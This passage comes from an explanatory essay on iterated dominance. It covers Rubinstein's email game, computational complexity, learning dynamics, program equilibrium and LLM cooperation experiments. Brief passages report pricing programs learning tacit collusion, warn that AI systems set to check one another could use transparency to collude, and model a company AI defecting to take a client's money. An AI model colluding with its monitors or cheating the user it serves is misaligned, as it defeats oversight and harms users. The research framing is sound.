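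By Monderer and Samet's measure, the players never come near common knowledge. With the original network, if Bob has received nothing, he assigns a probability of one third to good conditions. If Ann has sent one message, she assigns a probability of one third to Bob having received it, and the same applies at every later step. So even when many messages arrive and the players have many orders of knowledge, good conditions are not common p-belief for any p above one third.

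Suppose instead that in good conditions someone makes a single public announcement, which Ann and Bob each hear with probability 90%, independently of each other. If Ann hears it, she thinks there is a 90% chance that Bob did too, and he reasons the same way about her. The plan "attack if you heard it" is then an equilibrium, because 90% is above the 60% threshold. The announcement therefore helps them more than a thousand confirmed messages would, even though each might have missed it. Monderer and Samet proved more generally that if the payoffs are common p-belief with p close enough to 1, the players can still play any equilibrium in which each player's strategy is strictly better than the alternatives.

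Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that people would refuse to attack after many messages. He attributed the discrepancy to the fact that "human beings do not use mathematical induction when reasoning". Germano and colleagues tested this idea by adding doubts about rationality. If each player gives the other's rationality the same probability p at every order, the argument above still holds as long as 2p/3 exceeds 40%, meaning p exceeds 60%. A uniform doubt of 10% or 20% therefore does not make attacking rational. But if confidence fades as the chain gets longer, from 90% at the first order to 81% at the second and so on, it falls below 40% by the ninth order, and a player with enough messages can then rationally attack.

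### Beliefs that are close and choices that are not

In 2007 Jonathan Weinstein and Muhamet Yildiz proved that the electronic mail game is an example of a general result. Take any beliefs a player might have about the payoffs, including beliefs about others' beliefs, and any strategy that survives elimination under them. That strategy is the *only* survivor under some other beliefs that are as close as one likes to the first. The theorem requires that, for each strategy, the players have not jointly ruled out all payoffs that would make it strictly dominant. In the attack game with good conditions, both attacking and not attacking survive when the payoffs are common knowledge. Rubinstein's messages lead to nearby beliefs under which only not attacking survives, and other messages lead to nearby beliefs under which only attacking does.

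The theorem is a problem for any theory that selects among the surviving strategies, as Nash equilibrium and its refinements do, because a slight error in describing the players' beliefs could make the selected strategy the wrong one. Elimination does not have this problem. Germano and colleagues confirm that a strategy ruled out under some beliefs stays ruled out under all beliefs close enough to them. An analyst who is unsure about the players' beliefs can therefore trust the list of survivors, but has no reliable way to shorten it.

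This depends on what "close" means. Weinstein and Yildiz use the product topology, under which two sets of beliefs are close if they nearly agree up to some high order, however much they differ after that. Ann's beliefs after a thousand messages therefore count as very close to common knowledge of good conditions, since they differ only from about the thousandth order on. Critics object that this treats a large difference as a small one. Yi-Chun Chen and colleagues showed in 2010 that if beliefs must be close at all orders at once, the choices they support are also close.

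In *A Strategic Topology on Information Structures*, Bergemann, Morris and Veiel (2024) count two descriptions of what players know as close if, under both, the players very probably have approximate common knowledge (common p-belief with p near 1) that their beliefs are close. They prove that this is the loosest definition of closeness under which equilibrium outcomes change continuously, when players can coordinate through signals that have no bearing on the payoffs. By this standard the electronic mail game is far from common knowledge, because the players' beliefs in that game fail the test for every p above one third.

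The two notions suit different purposes. An analyst who questions Ann and Bob about their beliefs will learn a handful of orders of those beliefs at best, and the product topology correctly describes which situations she still cannot tell apart. But it is a poor measure of how similar two situations are for the players themselves, as the comparison with the public announcement shows.

Weinstein and Yildiz also assume common belief in rationality, and their result fails under some relaxations of that assumption. Germano and colleagues found that the jumps persist if players' confidence in one another stays above some threshold at every order, and disappear if it eventually falls to zero, however slowly. Heifetz and Kets (2013), in *Robust Multiplicity with a Grain of Naiveté*, reached a similar conclusion about players who might reason through only finitely many steps. Each player need only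 think it slightly possible that the other is limited in this way, or think that the other may think it possible. Several strategies can then survive under the original beliefs and all beliefs near them, and in the attack game both choices stay open after a long enough exchange of messages.

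## The cost of computing the elimination, and learning without it

Some players may reason through only a few steps because each further step takes time and effort. The effort needed for the whole elimination depends on how the game is described.

### Elimination in a payoff table

To check whether one row strictly dominates another, we compare them column by column. There are infinitely many mixtures of rows, but linear programming can search them all at once. Linear programming is a standard method for finding the best values of several quantities when every constraint is a limit on a weighted sum of them. *Complexity of (Iterated) Dominance* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2005) gives a linear program for this test.

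Suppose again that U pays Ann 2 against left and 0 against right, M pays the reverse, and D pays 0.9 against both. Give U a weight u and M a weight m, and find the smallest total weight that yields at least 0.9 in each column. The constraints are 2u ≥ 0.9 and 2m ≥ 0.9, so the smallest weights are 0.45 each, or 0.9 together. That leaves 0.1 to spare. Raising both weights to 0.5 gives a mixture that pays 1 in each column, so D is strictly dominated. If D pays 1 instead, the smallest total is exactly 1, nothing is left over, and D is not strictly dominated. (The test requires D's payoffs to be positive, which one can ensure by adding a constant to every entry.)

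Computers solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. Repeating the test keeps the work polynomial, because each round removes at least one strategy and so there are never more rounds than strategies. The order of strict elimination does not affect the result, so the computer never has to go back and try a different order.

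*A Note on Strategy Elimination in Bimatrix Games* (Knuth, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1988) gives a faster method for dominance by pure strategies. For each ordered pair of a player's strategies, the method counts the opposing strategies that prevent the first from dominating the second. In the game with rows x, y, z and columns l, c, r, only column r prevents x from dominating z, so the count is one. Deleting r lowers the count to zero, so z can be deleted. With 100 strategies per player, this reduces the work from on the order of 1.6 billion steps to on the order of 8 million.

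They also proved that the problem is P-complete, so it is among the polynomial problems least likely to be solved much faster with many processors. A computer has to make one deletion before it can find the deletions that follow from it.

### Where the computation becomes hard

Weak elimination is more complicated because the order can change the result. Gilboa, Kalai and Zemel (1993) showed in *The Complexity of Eliminating Dominated Strategies* that several questions about it are NP-complete. A proposed answer to an NP-complete problem is easy to check, but nobody knows a polynomial method for finding one. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some order of weak elimination removes a given strategy, even with two players and only 0 and 1 as payoffs.

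Their proof turns a list of logical conditions on true-or-false variables into a game. For each variable, one can delete either the strategy that stands for "true" or the one that stands for "false", but not both, and the order of elimination determines which. One can eliminate the target strategy only if these choices satisfy every condition. Finding a suitable order is therefore as hard as finding values that satisfy all the conditions, whereas removing all weakly dominated strategies in every round, as Bicchieri and Schulte recommend, takes only polynomial time.

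Strict elimination also becomes hard if a dominating mixture may use at most three pure strategies, which might seem a natural limit for a human player. The order of elimination then matters, and deciding whether a given strategy can be eliminated is NP-complete.

Even a polynomial-time algorithm is of little help if the payoff table is enormous. Ten players with ten strategies each need a table with ten billion cells. Many games can be described much more briefly than by their tables. In a Bayesian game, each player first learns something private, such as a hand of cards, and a strategy is a plan that gives an action for every possible hand. With 20 possible hands and three actions, a player has about 3.5 billion strategies, although the rules may fit on a page.

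For Bayesian games, Conitzer and Sandholm found that it is NP-complete to decide whether some other pure plan dominates a given plan. If mixed plans can also do the dominating, the test takes only polynomial time, because a linear program can vary the probabilities for each hand continuously instead of choosing one action. But repeated elimination by pure plans can take exponentially many rounds, even with three players and three actions each.

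Games played in turns have the same problem, since the table for a game can be exponentially larger than its tree. In *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games*, Ganzfried (2025) avoids converting the tree into a table by looking for single moves that are dominated at the point where a player would make them. His algorithm finds and removes such moves in time polynomial in the size of the tree, and he applied it to a form of poker in which players may only bet everything or fold.

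### Players who already know every consequence

The belief models behind the elimination theorem ignore all of this computation, because their players are logically omniscient, meaning that they believe every consequence of what they believe. If Ann knows the rules of a Bayesian game with billions of plans, she knows which plans survive elimination, even if no computer could work that out in her lifetime. She also knows whether any given 60-digit number is prime.

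The theorem does not require players to calculate anything, but an analyst who uses it to predict people's choices usually expects them to reach those choices by calculation, so it matters how much calculation this takes.

Halpern and Pass (2014), in *Algorithmic Rationality*, include this cost in the payoffs. In their opening example, a player sees a random odd number and can call it prime, call it composite or give up. A correct answer earns $2, a wrong one costs $1,000, and giving up earns $1. Always answering correctly therefore strictly dominates always giving up. But if finding the answer takes $1.50 worth of time, a correct answer is worth only 50 cents and giving up is better. Guessing is no way out, since it pays only if she is more than 99.9% sure. (The example works best with numbers of moderate length. Beyond about 2,900 binary digits, primes are so rare that calling every number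 composite earns more than a dollar on average.)

In their general model, each player chooses a computer program to play for her. Her payoff depends on what the programs do and on their complexity, which may reflect running time, memory or the use of random numbers. When complexity lowers payoffs in the prime-number game, giving up is no longer dominated. The elimination theorem still holds, but it applies to a game with different payoffs.

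Such costs can remove every Nash equilibrium. Suppose that in rock-paper-scissors, using a program that randomises costs a player one unit of payoff more than using one that does not. Randomising is then never a best response, because always playing some option in the mixture does at least as well before costs and costs less. But if neither player randomises, at least one of them would gain by switching to another option. Elimination still gives an answer, though a weak one, since always playing rock, always playing paper and always playing scissors all survive.

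The model still idealises the players by assuming that they know the cost of every program and can find the best one at no cost. Halpern and Pass consider this appropriate for players with enough experience of the programs. A beginner also has to work out whether a calculation is worth doing, and that takes further calculation.

### Learning to avoid dominated strategies

Players with enough experience may not need to reason about the others. Suppose Ann and Bob play the squared-distance game repeatedly, and each expects the other to repeat their last number. If both start at 50, they next pick 33.3, then 22.2, and after ten adjustments they pick 0.9. Neither has any belief about the other's rationality, yet their numbers fall by a third each time, as the ceiling does in each round of the elimination.

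In 1990 Paul Milgrom and John Roberts studied games in which a higher choice by one player makes higher choices more attractive to the others, as in this one. They proved that if players eventually respond sensibly to the range of recent play, their choices end up between the lowest and highest strategies that survive elimination.

Evolutionary models assume even less about the players. In the replicator dynamic, the growth rate of a strategy's share of the population equals the strategy's payoff minus the average payoff. If strategy A's payoff always exceeds strategy B's by at least ε, the ratio of B's share to A's shrinks at least as fast as e^(−εt), where t is time. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, the payoff from defecting is always 1 higher than the payoff from cooperating, so after ten units of time the ratio of cooperators to defectors has fallen by a factor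 of about 22,000.

Once B is rare, strategies that did well only against B lose their advantage and decline too. Larry Samuelson and Jianbo Zhang proved in 1992 that a broad class of such dynamics carries out iterated elimination. According to *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022), Josef Hofbauer and Jörgen Weibull showed the same for another class in 1996 but did not say how long it takes.

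An action is empirically dominated if some other action would have given a higher payoff in nearly every round so far. A domination-avoiding learning program almost never plays such actions in the long run. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) proves that if all players use programs of this kind, the share of rounds in which they play any strategy removed by iterated elimination of strategies dominated by pure strategies tends to zero.

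In the three-by-three game, l gives Bob a higher payoff than r in every round, so he nearly stops playing r. From then on, x gives Ann a higher payoff than z in nearly every round, so she nearly stops playing z. She does not need to know Bob's payoffs, or even that the other player is a person. Many standard algorithms belong to the class, including fictitious play, in which a player best-responds to how often the others have made each choice so far.

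When people or programs have played a game many times, seeing them choose only strategies that survive elimination is no evidence of common knowledge of rationality, because learning from payoffs would produce the same choices.

### Learners that keep dominated strategies

No regret, a common standard for learning algorithms, does not rule out dominated strategies. An algorithm has no regret if, in the long run, no single fixed action would have earned more on average than the algorithm did. Nisan and Zerah show how two no-regret learners can keep playing strategies that elimination removes.

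Two sellers set prices, and the cheaper one gets more of the customers. In one version, the competitive price is 2, and elimination removes all prices far from it. By Nisan and Zerah's formula, both sellers could charge 10 in 99% of rounds and 1,000 in the rest, matching each other in every round, and earn about 9.9 per round. A seller who always charged somewhat below 10 would earn only about 7. One who always charged somewhat below 1,000 would sell almost nothing in most rounds and earn about 9.8. Neither seller has any regret, because an undercutting price has to be fixed in advance while the other seller's price keeps changing.

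*Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) constructs games and no-regret algorithms in which every player uses a strictly dominated strategy in every round, while regret shrinks at the best possible rate. These algorithms follow a pattern chosen for the proof, and ordinary ones may behave better. When Nisan and Zerah ran two standard no-regret algorithms for a million rounds with 15 possible prices, both settled at the competitive price. A stricter standard does exclude dominated strategies. Under it, a learner has regret if it would have done better by replacing one of its actions with another every time it used that action.

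Josef Hofbauer and William Sandholm (2011) proved that every evolutionary dynamic meeting four mild conditions fails to eliminate a strictly dominated strategy in some game. One condition is that people sometimes adopt a good strategy that nobody is using. In their games the population never settles down, and a slightly worse copy of another strategy regularly does better than average. People keep adopting the copy at those times, although the original is always better.

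Dominated strategies can also survive when people learn by imitation, as Mertikopoulos and Viossat showed in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics* (2022). Imitation was long thought to eliminate them, since under the replicator dynamic a strategy spreads only in proportion to how many people already use it. But imitation can also favour rare strategies. Someone who asks several colleagues what they do and then weighs each option mentioned equally gives a rare option more weight than its share of users, and this advantage can outweigh a lower payoff.

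Random shocks to payoffs can reverse the result, because variability slows long-run growth. For example, a population that grows by 50% one year and shrinks by 40% the next ends up smaller, although its average growth rate is positive. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) cites Lorens Imhof's result that defection dies out in the prisoner's dilemma if the variance of the shocks to defection exceeds that of the shocks to cooperation by more than twice the larger of the two gains from defecting. With payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, both gains are 1, so a difference of more than 2 is enough.

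### How long the learning takes

Nisan and Zerah's theorem describes the long-run outcome of learning but not how long it takes to get there. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) showed that it can take a very long time. In the paper's test game, Ann and Bob each name a whole number from 1 to K and normally receive that number as their payoff. Ann receives a large penalty instead if her number is more than one above Bob's, and Bob receives it if his number is above Ann's.

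Ann's 2 is always safe, so it strictly dominates her 1. Once her 1 is gone, Bob's 2 is safe and dominates his 1. Ann's 3 then dominates her 2, and the elimination continues this way for 2K − 2 steps in total, until both name K, the best outcome for both.

Wu and colleagues studied a large family of standard algorithms that rank actions by their accumulated payoffs. If the penalty is at least 3K², there is at least a one in four chance that one player gives K zero probability for the first 3^(K−2) rounds, which is about 387 million rounds for K = 20. Each number has high payoffs until the elimination reaches it, so by then its accumulated score is high. The next number needs additional rounds in proportion to all those already played to overtake it, so the delays multiply from step to step. Algorithms that meet the stricter standard of regret did no better in simulations and were still stuck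 on the first few numbers after 100 million rounds.

Wu and colleagues' own algorithm remedies this by giving older payoffs less weight. When it chooses in round t, it multiplies a payoff from round s by (s/t)^β. With β = 18, a payoff from halfway through the history counts about 1/262,000 as much as the latest one. If all players use this algorithm, they eliminate every iteratively dominated strategy in a polynomial number of rounds, with high probability.

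The test game is a deliberately bad case. *Dominance Solvability in Random Games* (2021) also shows that, when payoffs are random, games that elimination solves completely quickly become rare as either player gets more strategies. Still, if a learner fails to reach a surviving strategy, the game may just not have gone on long enough.

### Programs that learn to cooperate

Some programs keep choosing a dominated action no matter how long they play. Most of the evidence concerns Q-learning, in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues had such programs set prices against each other. Without communicating, the programs typically earned profits about 70% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

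Nisan and Zerah attribute this to foresight. Calvano's programs base their prices on the previous round, and their estimates include later payoffs as well as the immediate one. A program can therefore learn that cutting its price today leads to low prices tomorrow. The same reasoning applies to the prisoner's dilemma. If Bob cooperates only as long as Ann has always cooperated, she gets 3 in every round by cooperating. If she defects, she gets 4 once and then at most 1 per round. Cooperating is dominated in a single round but not in the repeated game, so this behaviour does not contradict the elimination theorem.

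*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (2026) studies Q-learning programs that remember one round. Each program has two possible responses to each of the round's four possible outcomes, which gives 16 strategies and 256 pairs of strategies. The paper predicts cooperation from which of these pairs are stable under learning. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) maps levels of cooperation by how fast the programs learn and how much they value the future. Some settings lead to high cooperation, others to low cooperation and others to none.

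Foresight cannot explain all cooperation, because programs without memory cooperate too. In the simulations of *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), such programs settled on defection only when the gains from cooperation were small. Otherwise they cycled irregularly between cooperation and defection. They could not have been punishing each other, since they had no record of each other's past actions.

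The likely cause is that each program updates only its estimate for the action it has just taken. While both defect, their estimates for defecting fall towards 1. Once these drop below their estimates for cooperating, the programs may switch at about the same time, because they have similar histories of play, and each then receives 3 for cooperating. *Learned Collusion* (2023) describes how two such programs can get stuck in mutual defection for a while, because an occasional experiment with cooperation does badly against a defector, and how they can still escape.

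Some algorithms that use only their own payoffs do learn to defect. One of them, Exp3, divides each payoff by the probability with which it chose the action, which corrects for choosing some actions less often than others. The simple Q-learner makes no such correction. In effect, it compares the payoff from mutual cooperation with the payoff from mutual defection, whereas the proof that rational players avoid dominated strategies compares both actions against the same choice by the other player.

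## Players that can read, predict or copy one another

The lemma behind the elimination theorem assumes that Ann's choice gives her no evidence about Bob's. This assumption is doubtful if Bob is a copy of her, can read her code, or can tell from her face what she is about to do.

### When Ann's choice is evidence about Bob's

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, suppose Ann thinks that Bob will make the same choice as she does with probability q, whichever choice that is. Cooperating then gives her 3q on average. Defecting gives her 1 with probability q and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3q. Cooperating is better when

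3q > 4 − 3q,

which means when q is above 2/3. At q = 0.9, cooperating yields 2.7 and defecting 1.3, although defecting still pays exactly 1 more whatever Bob does.

Theories of rational choice differ on whether Ann may reason this way. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) set out the two main positions in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* Under evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey's work in 1965, Ann should treat her own choice as evidence about Bob's, so she should cooperate if q exceeds 2/3. Under causal decision theory, associated with David Lewis, she should count only what her choice causes. If she and Bob tend to match because they had the same teacher, her cooperating does not make him cooperate. He will cooperate with some probability p that she cannot affect, so cooperating is worth 3p, defecting is worth 1 + 3p, and she should defect.

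The two theories disagree only if Bob's choice matches Ann's without being caused by it. If Bob sees Ann's choice and copies it, her choice causes his, and both theories recommend cooperating.

An older argument for cooperation starts from common knowledge of rationality. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces it to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. According to this argument, if Ann and Bob are both fully rational and know it, they will reach the same answer, as two good students do on the same arithmetic problem. Ann is therefore choosing between both cooperating and both defecting, so she should cooperate. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Ken Binmore objected that a rational player must also be able to handle opponents who reason differently, and to exploit their mistakes.

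The elimination theorem derives mutual defection from a premise that sounds the same as Rapoport's. Under the theorem, two rational players do choose alike, as Rapoport claims, because both defect. But it does not follow that Bob would cooperate if Ann did. If she cooperated, she would not be rational in the theorem's sense, and Bob's rationality would give her no reason to expect him to cooperate too. Rapoport's argument requires a definition of "rational" that leaves open whether a rational player would play a dominated strategy.

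### Players whose intentions show

Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, study players whose intended moves may leak to their opponents. In their example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing always brings a small reward r, and being sued costs a larger penalty p. Each firm discusses its decision with its board, and the decision leaks to the other firm with probability ε. If a firm believes that the other will sue only in response to a leaked plan to sue, it expects r − εp from suing and 0 from not suing. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 20, a leak probability above 5% is enough to make not suing the better choice.

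*Translucent Players* (2016) uses similar beliefs to explain why people cooperate. Suppose Ann expects Bob to cooperate, but thinks that if she switched to defecting, he would notice with probability α and defect too. Switching would then give her 4(1 − α) + α = 4 − 3α, so she has no reason to switch if α is at least 1/3.

Halpern and Pass generalise this by changing the definition of a best response. Ann compares the payoff she expects from her strategy with the payoff she would expect if she switched, allowing for how others would react. They also strengthen common belief in rationality. Each player must believe that the others are rational and would still be rational if she switched strategies, that the others believe the same about their opponents, and so on.

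Under this assumption, the strategies that players can choose are exactly those that survive the repeated removal of *minimax dominated* strategies. A strategy is minimax dominated if the worst payoff from some alternative is higher than the best payoff from the strategy. Cooperating can give a payoff of 3, and defecting can give as little as 1, so cooperating survives. Adding the assumption that a player's switch never changes the others' strategies or beliefs gives ordinary iterated elimination again.

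How much of the original prediction remains depends on the game. In the three-by-three game with rows x, y, z and columns l, c, r, column r gives Bob at most 0 and l gives him at least 1, so r is eliminated. Row z then gives Ann 0 and x gives her at least 1, so z is eliminated too. The same four outcomes remain as before, even if the players can read, predict or copy one another. In van Benthem's game, nothing is eliminated. Column c can give Bob 1, and no other column guarantees him more. The squared-distance game, restricted to whole numbers to make it finite, also no longer yields any prediction. Ann loses 1,111 points by picking 100 if Bob also picks 100, but with any other pick she could lose more if he reacted in the worst way.

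This test is so weak because it allows any belief about how others would react, as long as the reaction is rational for them. Halpern and Pass leave open what follows if players think others will probably not notice a switch.

### Programs that read each other

Computer programs can be far more transparent than people. In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the other program's source code as input and then chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

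J. V. Howard and Preston McAfee had already described the simplest cooperative example, now known as CliqueBot, in the 1980s. It compares the other program's code with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. (A program can contain a description of its own code through a standard technique called quining.) If Ann and Bob both submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most 1, so she has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob.

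Tennenholtz used programs of this kind to prove that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least what the others cannot prevent her from getting (as stated in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024). In the prisoner's dilemma, that minimum is 1.

CliqueBot is fragile, however. As *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out, adding a comment to one of two copies makes them defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

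Barasz and colleagues avoid this with FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If its axioms prove only true statements, no program can exploit it. But it is not obvious what two FairBots do against each other, since each one's cooperation seems to depend on the other's.

They cooperate, because of a theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955. If a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

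1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if B is provable, A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so by step 1 both are true.
3. The system can carry out steps 1 and 2 itself, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B are true".
4. By Löb's theorem, it proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

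The two programs may differ in wording and even in programming language. A real program can search only for proofs up to some length, but the result still holds if that length is large enough. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) used the proof checker Lean to check results about such programs. Some of the results depend on an open question about how long the proofs must be.

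FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn it 4. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

### Running the other player

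It may be too hard to prove things about a large neural network, but one can still run it. If two programs each simulate the other before choosing, though, neither ever finishes. This regress led Binmore to call perfect rationality unattainable. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a program that avoids it by cooperating outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise running the other program and copying its choice. When two such programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches one that cooperates outright, and every program before it copies that choice, so both always cooperate. With ε at 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average.

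Suppose Ann instead submits a program that cooperates with probability s. Bob's program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)s, and her expected payoff is 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)s. If ε is below 2/3, this increases with s, so she does best by cooperating for certain.

With three players, each program would have to simulate two others, each of which would simulate two more, and the simulations may never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all programs the same random numbers, which fix in advance how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem.

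In Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, only one player can simulate the other, and must pay to do so. In one example, Alice considers letting a company's AI manage her $100,000. If the AI cooperates, she and the company each gain $25,000. If it defects, the company takes $150,000, including her $100,000. Without simulation, Alice expects the AI to defect, so she walks away. If she can pay $7,000 to run the AI first and see what it will do, there is a new equilibrium in which the company makes its AI defect 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts the AI without checking.

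The mixture is stable because each side is indifferent between its options. The company gets $25,000 by cooperating and an average of $25,000 (one sixth of $150,000) by defecting. Alice gets $16,250 on average whether she simulates or trusts. Both are better off than if she had walked away, but the company still cheats occasionally, because if it never did, Alice would have no reason to pay for simulations.

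Simulation can also hurt both sides. In another of their examples, two people can start a profitable business together, and one of them would then protect the money with a password. If the other could simulate her, he would learn the password and steal the money, so she would refuse to start the business.

### Whether this changes the game

A defender of the elimination theorem can reply that none of this concerns the prisoner's dilemma. Ann now chooses a program instead of choosing between cooperating and defecting, and Bob's choice of program does not depend on hers. Duclaux and colleagues define the program game as an ordinary strategic game, and Kovařík and colleagues treat simulation as one more option in the payoff table. The theorem then applies to the larger game.

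This reply is correct, and a small case shows its effect. Suppose the players may submit only three programs. Ann's payoffs are:

| Ann's program | Bob always cooperates | Bob always defects | Bob uses CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperate** | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| **CliqueBot** | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Always defecting strictly dominates always cooperating, so common knowledge of rationality rules out always cooperating. Always defecting and CliqueBot both survive, so the result may be mutual defection or mutual cooperation. CliqueBot never does worse than always defecting and sometimes does better, so eliminating weakly dominated programs as well leaves only mutual cooperation.

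If the players may submit any program that compares code, the theorem rules out none of them. For any program X that Ann might submit, Bob could submit one that cooperates if her code is exactly X and defects otherwise. X would then earn her at least 3, and any other program at most 1. Every program is therefore the best response to some program, so none is ever strictly dominated. Barasz and colleagues use a similar construction to show that no program does best against every opponent. On this reply the theorem still holds, but it no longer implies that the players will defect.

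The reply also holds only if the players really have the larger set of options. Kovařík and colleagues note that a player could hand over fake code or change it afterwards, and that a simulated AI might realise it is in a simulation. Barasz and colleagues ask whether sufficiently intelligent agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet", partly because they assume a perfectly reliable exchange of code.

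Duclaux and colleagues describe cases between full access and none, in which each program receives only a probability distribution over the programs it may be facing. If this distribution does not depend on the program the opponent submits, the player is in effect choosing an action in the original game, and defection is dominant again. In their simulations, more transparency led to more cooperation. They note that this is not always desirable, because AI systems assigned to check one another could use transparency to collude.

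One could model translucent players by writing the leaks into the rules of a larger game. Halpern and Pass decided against this because the rules would have to specify the probability of every leak, and strategies would have to cover endless reactions to reactions.

If the players' choices are merely correlated, as when Bob is a copy of Ann in another room, neither has any new option, so the payoff table is complete and there is no larger game to analyze. The theorem still holds, but if Ann is an evidential reasoner who cooperates with her copy, she does not meet its definition of a rational player. No proof from that definition can settle whether she is making a mistake, because that is a dispute about rational choice itself.

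### Language models facing visible code or a copy

Language models can write and read programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, began by testing how well models understand the programs they read. They gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against a player who always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the programs' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

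They then had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play one another. Each match lasted ten rounds, after which the models could read the opponent's last program and rewrite their own. The programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards, relying instead on simple rules such as repeating the opponent's last move. Models instructed to deceive did not earn much more than their opponents. This is weak evidence about program equilibrium, because cooperation in a repeated game does not require visible code.

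Kundu and colleagues tested correlation more directly, in a single prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the other. They told nine models that the other player's decision-making was X% similar to their own, that both would see this percentage, and that each was independently trying to maximise its own points. They collected ten answers for each percentage.

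When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When it gave a similarity figure, six of the nine models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, including 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% similarity, in 70% of cases, and never at the highest levels. GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout.

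The threshold above which cooperating is better depends on what "similar" means. If X is the probability that the two choices match, as in the calculation for Ann and Bob, the threshold is 75% with these payoffs. Most of the models that did a calculation instead assumed that the other player would copy them with probability X and otherwise defect. Cooperating is then worth 2X and defecting 1, so the threshold is 50%. Kundu and colleagues retested five models with the payoff from mutual cooperation raised to 5, which lowers the second threshold to 20%. Three of the five cooperated almost always once similarity reached a level between 10% and 30%.

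The models' written reasoning reflects the dispute between the two decision theories. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, and defected. Others treated their own choice as evidence of what the other player would choose, while still aiming to maximise their own payoff. Kundu and colleagues also cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.7, in which greater capability was associated with more support for evidential decision theory.

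Some of the cooperation had no justification under either theory. When the prompt described the similarity figure as a comparison of random coin tosses or die rolls, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated more as the figure rose. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly identified it as noise but still cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when it reached 100%. Evidential reasoning requires the figure to be evidence about this particular choice, which random tosses and rolls don't provide.

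Playing an actual copy does not always help either. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play each other in several kinds of games. Identical reasoning brought the copies closer to the best joint result in games where both players do best by choosing the same action, but it made them more likely to choose the same action in games where they do best by choosing different ones. In those games, neither copy had a reason to take one role rather than the other.

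## Depth of reasoning in experiments with people and language models

In most one-time games, players can't read or copy one another and have only the payoffs to go on. Experimenters have used such games to test how far the elimination theorem's assumptions hold for real players. No experiment can test all of common belief in rationality, because it includes infinitely many orders of belief. But four rounds of elimination in a finite game require only the first three orders, and an experiment can test each of them.

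### What a choice can reveal

A single choice often doesn't show which of the theorem's assumptions a player meets, so a good experiment tests them separately. To test Ann's own rationality, it gives her a decision where one choice is best whatever she believes. To test whether she believes that Bob is rational, it gives her a decision where her best choice depends on Bob avoiding a dominated strategy. Testing each further order of belief requires a decision that depends on one more round of elimination.

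Experimenters also have to distinguish elimination from level-k reasoning, which often leads to similar choices. A level-0 player makes some fixed, unreasoned choice. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In the squared-distance game, if level 0 picks the midpoint of 50, the two kinds of reasoning proceed as follows:

| Steps | Pick of a level-k player | Highest pick that elimination leaves |
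|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
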